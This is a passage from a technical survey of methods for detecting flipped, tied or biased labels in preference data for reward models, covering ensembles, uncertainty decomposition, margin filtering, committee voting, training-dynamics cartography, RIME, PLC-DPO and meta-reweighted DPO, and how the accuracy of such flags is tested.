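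Training several full models is expensive, so some researchers train only several final layers, or heads, on one shared network. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) partly trains a 2-billion-parameter model with one head, adds nine more, freezes the network and trains all ten heads on the same data. Each head has only 2,048 weights, and none can use information that the frozen network fails to represent. Linear heads like these would also tend to converge on the same solution with enough training, so part of their disagreement may only reflect where each one started and when training stopped. For ensembles of small neural-network heads, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head close to its random starting weights, which preserves some variety.

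Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task. On the two preference datasets, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. An ensemble with varied pretraining also selected better summaries. At the largest size, its choices beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model.

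Reward models with varied pretraining still shared errors. When the researchers trained an assistant against the ensemble, about half of its answers ended up containing lists, although lists appeared in only about 8% of the preferred responses in the data and a similar share of the rejected ones. All the reward models favored the lists, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the error.

Larger differences require models with different training data or architectures. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) groups ensembles by how closely their members are related, from models that differ only in their random seed to pairs from successive model generations, such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Even some of the most distant pairs share part of their early training.

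### Too little data and divided opinion

A reward model's prediction for a pair can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar examples. This *epistemic* uncertainty shrinks with more data. Uncertainty is *aleatoric* when people really do differ or the responses are equally good, and more data then only measures the split more precisely.

*RewardUQ* gives a standard formula that separates the two. Let p be the probability that one model assigns to the recorded label. Then

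total uncertainty = variance of p across the models + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric.

In the question about poaching an egg, practiced cooks prefer the short answer and beginners prefer the long one. Suppose the dataset contains thousands of similar cooking questions with one label each, and half the annotators are practiced cooks and half are beginners. Ten models trained on this data should all learn that either answer wins half the time, so each gives p = 0.5 and a margin of zero. The variance across models is 0 even though the annotators are evenly split, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.25.

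On a prompt about a subject that barely appears in the data, five models might give p = 0.95 and the other five 0.05. The variance of p across the models is then about 0.20, and the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.05. The total is still 0.25, but most of it would disappear with more data.

Models trained on identical data can also fail to reveal epistemic uncertainty. If the dataset has only 100 such cooking comparisons, and by chance 70 of the labels come from cooks, all ten models may learn a margin of about 0.85 in favor of the short answer, so they agree with each other but are wrong about the population. Resampling the data for each model would reveal some of this uncertainty, because the predicted probabilities would vary by about 5 percentage points.

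Ensemble spread is therefore a poor measure of human disagreement. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, since even perfectly reliable and confident people can label the same item differently. The most common reasons for disagreement fit this description, and more training data would remove little of the disagreement they cause. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs from Anthropic's data on which the study's annotators disagreed, and attributed 28% of the disagreement to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion.

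*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that an ordinary reward model represents divided opinion as a smaller margin. The paper instead gives each response a mean reward and a variance, but comparisons alone can't determine both. A 60% preference fits a reward gap of 0.4 with no variation between people, or a gap of 2 with variation of about 8. The method needs two fixed reference points to distinguish these cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures model uncertainty by ensemble disagreement and preference uncertainty by variability among annotators. The preference measure requires several people's judgments, which datasets with one label per pair don't have.

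### Why the spread is high at both ends

It might seem natural to flag the pairs with the highest spread, but many of them have perfectly good labels. Wang and colleagues sorted their training pairs by mean margin into 20 groups and found that the average spread formed a U. It was low and stable in the middle and rose toward both ends. The three example pairs from their paper follow the same pattern:

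| Pair | Mean margin | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a tough one" chosen over sensible study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| One question about a running routine chosen over another | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| Refusal to give a singer's address chosen over compliance | 9.16 | 0.99 |

Flagging every spread above 0.9 would mark the refusal, whose label is fine, and miss the study advice, whose label is almost certainly wrong.

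Wang and colleagues suggest that models differ in how readily they fit obviously wrong labels, and that very strong preferences contain simple patterns that models learn unreliably. Differences in scale between models may also explain much of the curve. If one model's margins are all 10% larger than another's, the two will differ by 0.9 on a margin of 9 and by almost nothing on a margin near zero. In the table, the spread is 13% of the mean for the study advice and 11% for the refusal. We would expect similar percentages like these if scale were the main cause, but two examples aren't enough to establish that.

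The models can differ a lot on the size of a margin and still all agree on its sign. With ten margins, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so every model scored the sensible study advice at least 3.6 points higher. The U turns upside down when margins are converted to probabilities, with a spread of about 5 percentage points for the running questions and well under 1 point for the other two pairs. A wide spread in probability therefore marks a close call, while a wrong label on an easy pair is more likely to show up as a large negative mean margin and a nearly unanimous vote against the label.

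Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that the spread carries little information about the quality of ordinary responses. They trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a larger model, then compared the gap between their scores with the larger model's rating of each response. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses generated to make the models disagree. This test concerns the quality of single responses rather than the correctness of labels, but most responses in a preference dataset are ordinary.

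### Keeping pairs with large, consistent differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose keeping only the pairs whose two responses get very different scores. Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs have just one label. If a share p of people would prefer the chosen response, the ideal loss would count both sides:

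−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Ordinary training uses −log σ(m), as if everyone agreed. The two differ by (1 − p) times the margin. Lin and colleagues average the square of this difference over the dataset and get

mean squared error = [variance of p + (1 − mean of p)²] × mean of m²

The bracket is small when p is high and similar across pairs. If p is 0.9 for every pair, the bracket equals 0.01. If p is 1 for half the pairs and 0.8 for the rest, the mean of p is still 0.9, but the bracket doubles to 0.02. If p is 0.6 for every pair, the bracket is 0.16. "Consistent" here means similar from pair to pair, not agreement among several models.

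The derivation separates the bracket from m² by assuming that the two are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues estimate p from the margin itself. For an individual pair, the error in the loss is zero at an exact tie and largest at a margin of about 1.3, so the derivation doesn't justify dropping ties. The argument works better for gradients, which determine how the model changes. Using one label shifts a pair's gradient with respect to the margin by 1 − p, which is largest for ties if the label always follows the majority. The average square of this shift equals the bracket.

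In practice, they train one reward model on all the data, calculate the absolute difference between the two scores in each pair, and discard the pairs with the smallest differences. This treats a margin of −5.86 the same as one of +5.86. The filter therefore removes pairs with similar scores but keeps pairs that the model confidently ranks in the opposite order to their labels, and it leaves those labels unchanged. The derivation ignores such pairs by assuming that p is at least one half.

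To check the metric, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half the pairs, and it agreed with 83% of the original labels. In the fifth with the smallest differences, it gave the same answer all 12 times for fewer than 40% of the pairs.

Filtering improved the final assistants. With Llama 2 7B, when the reward model was trained on the top 60% of pairs, the assistant's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses 89.8% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 80.1% using all the data and 80.5% using the best random subset. Filtering raised the win rate from 64.3% to 75.0% for Mistral 7B and from 64.8% to 69.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model. These are the best results from several cutoffs, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The reward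 models' accuracy on test labels was about the same with or without the filter. Scores on tests for sycophancy and other risky traits varied with the cutoff but were lower overall than the baseline's.

### Voting by a committee

An ensemble can use models that weren't trained on the suspect data. Yeh and colleagues proposed a committee of public reward models, and Yeh and Li tested two voting rules. *VoteAll* flags a pair if every model scores the rejected response higher. *VoteMaj* flags it if more than half do, which is at least four in their committee of six, so a tie does not flag the pair. Counting votes avoids putting different models' scores on a common scale, but a margin of −0.01 counts as much as one of −6.

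Committee voting also takes less compute. Yeh and Li scored Anthropic's 160,000 pairs with six public models in under 6 hours on four H200 GPUs, while training and applying eight models of their own took up to 16 hours.

Voting works better when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of six models prefers the worse response in 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six oppose a correct label is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000, and the chance that all six oppose a flipped label is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the six always vote alike, the ensemble is no better than one model.

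| How the six models vote | VoteAll: flips caught | VoteAll: correct labels flagged | VoteMaj: flips caught | VoteMaj: correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2,621 | 6 | 9,011 | 1,526 |
| Three always vote alike | 4,096 | 144 | 7,936 | 8,784 |
| All six always vote alike | 8,000 | 18,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 |

When the six reward models make independent errors, almost none of VoteAll's flags are false alarms, but it misses most flipped labels. VoteMaj catches 90% of the flipped labels, and about one in seven of its flags is a false alarm. When all six models vote alike, the two rules flag the same comparisons, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

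The middle row matters because three of Yeh and Li's six models share a base model, Gemma 2 27B. If those three always voted together, no majority could form without them, and VoteMaj would flag nearly six times as many correct labels as an independent committee would. They presumably don't agree that closely, since their makers trained them differently. But even unrelated models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, so a real committee will do worse than the top row.

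As with a single outside model, neither rule will catch a bias that the whole committee shares with the labels.

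## Loss trajectories and dataset cartography

The margins and votes described so far come from models that have finished training. Tracking a pair's margin during training can also show that a model ranked the pair against its label for most of the run before memorizing the label.

### Regular patterns first, exceptions later

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorize the examples that contradict those patterns. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding from earlier research on noisy labels to justify trusting the examples with the lowest loss.

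In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain the effect with a photo of a bird labeled "dog." Training on this photo pushes the network to predict "dog" for it, while training on correctly labeled photos of similar birds pushes the network to predict "bird." There are many correctly labeled photos, so at first their influence is stronger.

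The same applies to a flipped comparison pair. If the data records 15 as the better answer to "What is 15% of 80?", training on that label raises the pair's margin, while training on the other arithmetic pairs lowers it.

The loss function helps explain why the model fits flipped pairs later in training. Each pair pushes its own margin m upward with strength σ(−m). All margins are near zero at the start, so if 10% of the labels are flipped, those pairs supply 10% of the total push. Suppose the clean pairs later reach a margin of 2.5 while the flipped ones are at −0.5. Each clean pair then pushes with strength 0.08 and each flipped pair with 0.62, so the flipped 10% supply nearly half of the total. If training continues and the model is large enough, it will memorize the flipped pairs.

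### The statistics, rewritten for a pair

Researchers first turned this observation into statistics for ordinary classifiers. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) tracks the probability that a model gives to each example's recorded label after every epoch, or full pass over the data. It calls the mean of these probabilities *confidence* and their standard deviation *variability*. *Correctness* is the share of epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label.

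Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn," those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn," and those with high variability are "ambiguous." Labeling errors were common in the hard-to-learn region. Changing 1% of the labels and retraining lowered confidence in the altered labels. Confidence also tended to be higher on examples where human annotators agreed.

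Pleiss and colleagues averaged margins instead of probabilities. They defined the margin as the network's raw output for the recorded class minus its highest raw output for any other class, and called its average over training the *area under the margin*. Toneva and colleagues had proposed a simpler measure in 2019, the number of *forgetting events* for each example. A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies an example correctly at one point in training and incorrectly at a later one.

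A comparison pair is a classification problem with two classes, and the two responses' scores are the raw outputs. If m is the reward margin at each checkpoint, the statistics become:

- confidence: the average of σ(m)
- variability: the standard deviation of σ(m)
- correctness: the share of checkpoints at which m is positive
- area under the margin: the average of m
- forgetting events: the number of times m goes from positive to negative

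The area under the margin applies to preference comparisons without adaptation. The only alternative to the recorded label is that the rejected response is better, so the margin Pleiss and colleagues use is the reward margin, and their statistic is the average reward margin over training.

### Four pairs over four checkpoints

Suppose a researcher saves a reward model at four points in training and scores the same four pairs each time. The clean pair has 12 as the chosen answer to the percentage question, and the flipped pair has 15 as the chosen answer to a similar question. The tied pair is about the grey cat's name. The biased pair is about the Great Wall, and annotators chose the more agreeable response in this pair and in similar ones throughout the dataset.

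| Pair | Margins | Average margin | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 4 of 4 |
| Flipped | −1.0, −1.5, −0.5, 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1 of 4 |
| Tied | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 2 of 4 |
| Biased | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 4 of 4 |

At the last checkpoint the flipped pair has a margin of 1.0, so a flag for negative margins would miss it, but its average margin over the four checkpoints is still −0.5. Its losses reflect the same history, at 1.31, 1.70, 0.97 and 0.31, compared with 0.47, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03 for the clean pair.

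The biased pair looks cleaner than the clean pair on every statistic that separates them, because the other pairs support its label.

Dataset cartography calls high-variability examples "ambiguous", which is misleading here. The tied pair is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, but it has the lowest variability in the table because its probability stays near one half. The flipped pair has the highest because the model first gave its label a low probability and then memorized it. A researcher who looked for ties among the high-variability pairs would find the flipped label instead. A tie is easier to recognize from an average margin near zero and low variability.

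The flipped pair's place on the map also depends on when training stops. Without the fourth checkpoint, its confidence is 0.28 and its variability only 0.08, which puts it closer to the hard-to-learn region. Pleiss and colleagues stopped collecting margins before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) because networks memorize most of their difficult examples after that point.

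Forgetting events are less useful for finding flips. The flipped pair has none because the model didn't agree with its label until the end, while the tied pair has one because its margin happened to dip below zero. *SOI Matters* (2025), a study of language models' training dynamics, found forgotten examples from a Persian dataset in all three regions of the map, with more in the ambiguous region than elsewhere.

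### Choosing a cutoff for the average

Averaging margins over training reduces noise as well as keeping information from earlier epochs. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one clean and one mislabeled image, the margins crossed several times during training, but their running averages separated after the first few epochs and stayed apart.

To choose a cutoff for suspiciously low average margins, they deliberately mislabeled a random sample of images by assigning them to an extra, made-up class. They then trained the network and recorded the average margins of these images. They counted any other image as mislabeled if its average was below the 99th percentile of these margins. They then repeated the procedure with a different random sample so that they could also check the images they had deliberately mislabeled the first time.

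The method worked well on images with random label errors. When 40% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, removing the flagged photos cut a network's test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. This was close to the 9.7% it reached when trained on only the correctly labeled photos. On a set of web photos with no artificial label errors, removing the 17.8% that the method flagged lowered the error from 21.4% to 19.8%.

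A comparison pair has only two possible labels, so researchers can't add an extra class. They can instead reverse the labels of a few randomly chosen pairs, but this corrects any labels that were already wrong. If 10% of the original labels are flipped, about one in ten reversals restores the correct label, so the 99th percentile of the reversed group falls among clean pairs. The cutoff would have to be below the 90th percentile, by an amount that depends on the flip rate the researcher is trying to find.

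Having only two classes also makes it harder to separate mislabeled examples from clean ones. In CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, the wrong labels on bird photos are spread over the other classes, so each wrong class accounts for only about 4% of the photos and "bird" remains by far the most common label. With 40% of comparison labels flipped, all the errors fall on the same wrong answer, and a model that learns the frequencies perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%. The corresponding margin is 0.41 for a clean label and −0.41 for a flipped one.

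Pleiss and colleagues tested a similar case by moving all the errors from each class into one neighboring class. Their method found most of the errors at a 20% error rate but missed many at 30% and 40%, because the planted errors had much lower margins than the real errors. Their results with scattered errors therefore probably overstate how well the method would work on comparison pairs.

### When training lasts one epoch

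All these statistics assume that the model is trained on each example several times. Developers often train on comparison pairs for only one epoch, partly to avoid memorization, so each pair directly affects the model only once and there is no series of epochs to average over.

One way around this is to save several checkpoints within the epoch and score the whole dataset with each. Swayamdipta and colleagues discuss measuring at training steps instead of epochs. Checkpoints saved before the model trains on a pair weren't trained on its label, so they act like held-out models for that pair. However, a pair used early in the epoch has few such checkpoints, and they come from a model that has learned little. Scoring a pair takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it, so ten rounds of scoring take about three times as much computation as the training run.

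A researcher can also train a smaller model for several epochs to collect the statistics, then discard it. In Pleiss and colleagues' tests, image networks of different depths and designs ranked examples almost identically, with a rank correlation of 98%. It is unclear whether this holds for reward models. A small reward model may score the worse response higher, contradicting a correct label, because it can't evaluate the reasoning in the better one.

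The option that needs the least compute is to record the margin that the training run already computes for each pair, just before it updates on that pair. This gives only one margin per pair, not a trajectory. The margins also come from different stages of training, so a low margin at the start of the run is much weaker evidence of a mislabel than the same margin near the end.

### Maps of preference data

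Cartography is still used for classifiers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses it to choose images of handwritten digits for people to label, drawing from the easy, ambiguous and hard regions. Direct applications to comparison pairs seem rare.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in name to dataset cartography, but its map doesn't use training dynamics. Lee and colleagues score all the responses to a prompt with an outside model, then plot the average score against the variance. With two responses, the variance is the square of half the margin. A prompt has low variance if its responses are about equally good, however quickly a model learns their labels.

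They then trained models on the third of the data with low variance and high average scores. With Llama 3 8B and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 17.5% on the full dataset to 25.2%. With ordinary DPO, the win rate was 18.2% on the full dataset and 17.7% on the smaller set. The benefit seems to depend on the training method, though nearly matching the full dataset with a third of the data is still useful.

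Lee and colleagues also use the map to look for wrong labels. For each prompt, they calculate the cosine similarity between the annotated ratings and the outside scores, and treat a low value as a sign of a possible labeling error. This measure is weak when all the numbers are positive. If the ratings of four responses are 5, 4, 4 and 3, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 give a similarity of 0.996, but the same scores in the opposite order still give 0.966. Subtracting each list's average first would change the second figure to −1.

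Other methods use training dynamics to learn a weight for each pair. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) describe two of them in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. MetaPO tracks how a pair's margin evolves, how much its learning fluctuates, and how far the model has moved from the reference model. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* combines a pair's learning difficulty, the model's agreement with the label, and the model's confidence in generating the responses. These inputs resemble cartography's statistics, but both methods produce a training weight rather than a map that someone can inspect.

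### Different pairs with the same trajectory

Suppose the longer answer is better in most of a dataset's arithmetic pairs, and the model learns to prefer length. In one pair, the shorter answer is right and is correctly labeled as better. The model at first favors the longer answer, then memorizes the label, and the margins could easily be −1.0, −1.5, −0.5 and 1.0, the same as the flipped pair's. All the statistics above are computed from the margins alone, so no rule based on them can tell the two pairs apart.

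A rare pair can also look similar because the model learns little about it from other pairs. If only one comparison in the data concerns Welsh verse forms, its margin may stay near zero until the model memorizes the label, or drift below zero because of some irrelevant feature. The margin can behave the same way when a label reflects a sincere preference that few annotators share.

Pleiss and colleagues expected this problem and distinguished mislabeled photos from correctly labeled photos of uncommon dog breeds, which are hard to learn but useful. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes and mostly correct labels, their method flagged 13% of the data, and removing it lowered the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. A method based on cross-validation flagged 27%, and removing those photos raised the error to 38.2%, probably because many of them were hard examples with correct labels.

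Comparison pairs show a milder version of the effect even without flipped labels. When Pang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with large and small rating gaps, loss fell more slowly on the small-gap pairs, and accuracy and margins were lower. *Smart Cuts* (2025), which applies cartography to code with security flaws, lists mislabeling as one reason an example stays hard to learn, along with noise and inherent complexity.

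More data or a more capable model can separate some of these cases. Additional pairs about Welsh verse should raise the margin of a correct label and lower that of a flipped one. A more capable model may understand the short arithmetic answer without memorizing it, although larger models also tend to memorize faster. Someone has to read the pairs that remain ambiguous.

### Two thresholds in RIME

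Some methods act on suspicious labels during training. Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for simulated robots, where each comparison is between two short clips of movement. At each update of the reward model, RIME keeps the pairs with losses below a lower threshold, reverses the labels of pairs with losses above an upper threshold, and leaves out those in between.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every clean pair is at most ρ, so the model gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ). If someone reverses such a label, the recorded one has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss is at least

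−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

With ρ at 0.2, a flipped pair must have a loss of at least 1.71, well above that of any clean pair. RIME estimates ρ from the highest loss among the pairs it trusted in the previous update. It also adds a margin to the threshold, which shrinks from three standard deviations of the loss to one as training proceeds. The margin is needed because the robot's behavior keeps changing and new kinds of clips have high losses at first.

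The argument fails for near-ties. A true tie has a loss of about 0.69 under either label. If the trusted set includes ties, ρ is at least 0.69, so under the exact formula, flipped pairs can also have losses as low as 0.69.

RIME fixes the upper threshold at 3 log 10, or about 6.9, so it reverses a label only when the model assigns that label a probability below 0.001. This corresponds to a margin below about −6.9.

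Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with a scripted teacher that knew the true reward but gave the wrong answer up to 30% of the time. At the 30% error rate, a simulated arm trained with RIME pressed a button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for the same learning algorithm without RIME. Success fell to 51% without the upper threshold and to 35% without the lower one. A simpler rule that discarded high-loss pairs, gradually increasing the discarded share to 30%, reached 74%. With only five runs per method and standard deviations above 20 points, the difference between 74% and 80% could be chance.

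In the RIME study, five students with no robotics background also taught a simulated robot to do backflips. The students disagreed with an expert-designed reward on nearly 40% of comparisons, but RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels. This suggests that RIME can tolerate human errors, but the evidence comes from one task with an unusually clear goal.

### Clean, flipped and tied weights in PLC-DPO

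PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, brings a similar idea to language models but replaces the hard thresholds with weights. Each pair gets a clean weight, a flip weight and a tie weight, which sum to one. The weights depend on z, the number of standard deviations the pair's DPO margin is above or below the running average. The clean weight grows as z rises, the flip weight grows as z falls, and the tie weight shrinks as z moves away from zero in either direction.

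The clean weight controls an ordinary DPO loss, the flip weight controls a DPO loss with the label reversed, and the tie weight controls a penalty on large margins in either direction. If the three weights start equal and the method's sensitivity settings are all 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a flip weight of 96%, so training mostly reverses its label. When no weight stands out, the method falls back on ordinary DPO.

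Early margins carry little information, so PLC-DPO begins with ordinary DPO and phases in the corrections. The first 20% of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. In tests on a small model, removing this warm-up and the confidence check lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%. But in a one-epoch run, the warm-up leaves flipped labels in the early batches almost uncorrected.

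Cho and colleagues tested the method on 57 combinations of training data, base model and benchmark. Its answers beat ordinary DPO's 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The gain was negligible on two fairly clean datasets, with win rates of 50.6% and 50.2%. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in those datasets, the win rate rose to about 70% on three benchmarks.

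PLC-DPO finds individual flips less reliably. With 20% of the labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unmodified pair 73% of the time. The average flip weight was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for unmodified pairs. Because there were four times as many unmodified pairs, they received more than 60% of the total flip weight. Some of them presumably had natural labeling errors, but many must have been harder pairs with correct labels.

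Ties also tend to look like flips. Suppose the cat-name pair has a margin of 0.3, while the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Its z is −1.7, and under the same simplified settings as before, its flip weight is 94%. The effect is weaker in Cho and colleagues' data. They mixed pairs with equal ratings into a dataset and scored them with a model trained on the original data. The flip weight distinguished the ties from the other pairs slightly better than the tie weight did, ranking them correctly 66% of the time compared with 62%.

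On MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they were split and 0.100 when most called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but even the highest is too small to have much effect on training.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the model in training and its frozen reference share systematic errors.

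### Learned weights in meta-reweighted DPO

Qu and colleagues' method, from July 2026, gives each pair a weight that can cancel the effect of flipped labels on average, without reversing any labels. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20. If 20% of labels are flipped, only 74% of the labels will favor A, and ordinary DPO will learn a margin of 1.05. Giving labels for A about 3.2 times the weight of labels for B restores the margin to 2.20.

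The right weights aren't known in advance, so a small network learns them from the pair's DPO margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards. The language model takes a trial training step using the current weights. The method then rewords prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weight network so that the trial step makes the model's preferences more stable under rewording. This check includes only pairs where the model prefers one response with at least 60% probability.

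The method's advantage is that it needs no verified labels. But a stable preference can still be wrong, since a model that prefers flattering answers will probably still prefer them after the prompt is reworded.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's conversations, with 20% to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared the results with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, with ties allowed.

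| Data | Labels flipped | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% |
| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 61.1% |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% |
| Conversations | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Conversations | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 74.0% |
| Conversations | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% |

The weights separate flipped from unflipped labels best on the summaries with 20% of labels flipped. Qu and colleagues suggest that one epoch may be too short to learn a clear separation at the highest noise level. Much of the benefit seems to come from the margin alone. With 30% of labels flipped, using σ(m) as a fixed weight, with no learned network, won 63.9% of comparisons on the conversations and 61.5% on the summaries.

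On the conversations with 40% of labels flipped, the two average weights were almost the same, yet the method beat ordinary DPO in 40.6% of comparisons and lost 16.6%. A method that corrects the loss for the overall flip rate, without judging individual pairs, won 41.4%. Producing a better assistant is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the flipped labels.

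## How the accuracy of a flag is tested

A flag can mark a correct label or miss a wrong one. *Precision* is the share of marked pairs whose labels are wrong. *Recall* is the share of all wrong labels that the flag marks. Calculating either requires knowing which labels are wrong, and preference data doesn't include that information. Researchers instead add errors on purpose and count how many the flag marks, compare its marks with a second opinion on the labels, or check whether a model trained on the cleaned data performs better than one trained on the original.

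### Reversing labels or removing pairs

Precision matters most when a researcher decides what to do with the marked pairs. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are flipped, and a flag marks 2,000 pairs, of which 1,200 are actually flipped. Its precision and recall are both 60%. Reversing the marked labels corrects 1,200 errors but makes 800 correct labels wrong. Together with the 800 flips the flag missed, that leaves 1,600 wrong labels, or 16%. Removing the marked pairs instead leaves 800 wrong labels among 8,000 pairs, or 10%.

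| Rightly marked, out of 2,000 | Wrong after reversing | Wrong after removing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (chance) | 32% | 20% |
| 800 | 24% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 1,200 | 16% | 10% |
| 1,800 | 4% | 2.5% |

Reversing the marked labels lowers the error rate only if more than half of the marks are right, while removing the marked pairs lowers it whenever the flag does better than chance. But removal leaves fewer correct labels, 7,200 in the 60% case compared with 8,400 after reversing. The 800 correct pairs that removal discards probably include many useful hard examples.

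### Finding planted flips

The most common test is to reverse a random share of the labels, keep a list of the reversed pairs, and count how many the flag marks. This gives exact numbers, but the list leaves out errors that were already in the data. If 10% of 10,000 labels are already wrong and researchers reverse 2,000 at random, about 200 of those reversals correct an existing error, and about 800 original errors remain among the untouched pairs. A perfect flag would mark the 1,800 new errors and the 800 old ones, or 2,600 pairs in total. Its recall against the list would be 90%, but its precision would be only 69%. Cho and colleagues mention this problem in their test of PLC-DPO and caution against reading its flip weights as an audit of the data.

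Random flips also make a flag look more accurate because many of them land on easy pairs, as they did in the tests of PerpCorrect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* shows how much a flag's accuracy depends on the setting. Its method, RW-DPO, gives every pair a weight between 0 and 1. Pairs that the model agrees with, or contradicts only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1, and any lower weight counts as a flag. In a simulation with flips only on clear-cut comparisons, where the true margin was at least 3.5, RW-DPO caught 95% of the flips with a precision of 91%. The researchers then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. RW-DPO caught only 30% to 31% of these flips, and its precision ranged from 24% to 50%, so reversing every flagged label would have broken at least as many labels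 as it fixed.

Some flips can't be identified with confidence from one label, even by someone who knows the pair's true margin d. If a flipped and an unflipped label are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 3% at a margin of 3.5. The paper also proves that margins somewhat above log n are enough to recover every flip among n pairs. For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2, and few real comparisons have margins that large.

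Researchers can plant more realistic errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a flip depend on the pair, then compares the flip probabilities its method learns with the ones used to generate the data. It finds that the method captures the relation between flips and a length-based feature. But the researchers still chose what causes the errors. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the method's statistical guarantee holds only if its model of the flip probability is correct, which nobody can confirm for real annotators.

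### Asking for a second opinion

Comparing flags with another judge's labels tests them on errors already in the data, not planted ones. Wang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4 relabel their pairs by margin group. But when the judge and the original label disagree, either could be wrong. The number of suspect labels also depends on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates the noise in Anthropic's data at 39%, well above the quarter of pairs with negative margins in Wang and colleagues' study.

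Relabeling by people is better evidence if they take enough care. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested three ways of having annotators check comparison pairs, then retrained a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, it rose by 1.1. Under the full protocol, annotators also had to look up facts in a search engine and have code run to check that it worked, and the score rose by 3.2. In a related experiment, filtering with language-model judges alone added 0.1. These scores measure how useful the data is, not how accurate the labels are, but they suggest that a quick second look misses many errors.

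### Training on the cleaned data

Many papers skip the labels and test only the final model, which is weak evidence about the flag, as Qu and colleagues' results showed. In the UltraFeedback experiment with planted flips, models trained with RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels 54.1% and 54.0% of the time on average. RW-DPO aimed 26% to 51% of its total correction at flipped pairs, depending on the flip rate. PLC-DPO aimed 10%, 20% and 30% at them when 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped, which is what spreading the correction at random would do. (Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO did better than chance in their own tests, so its accuracy seems to depend on the setup.)

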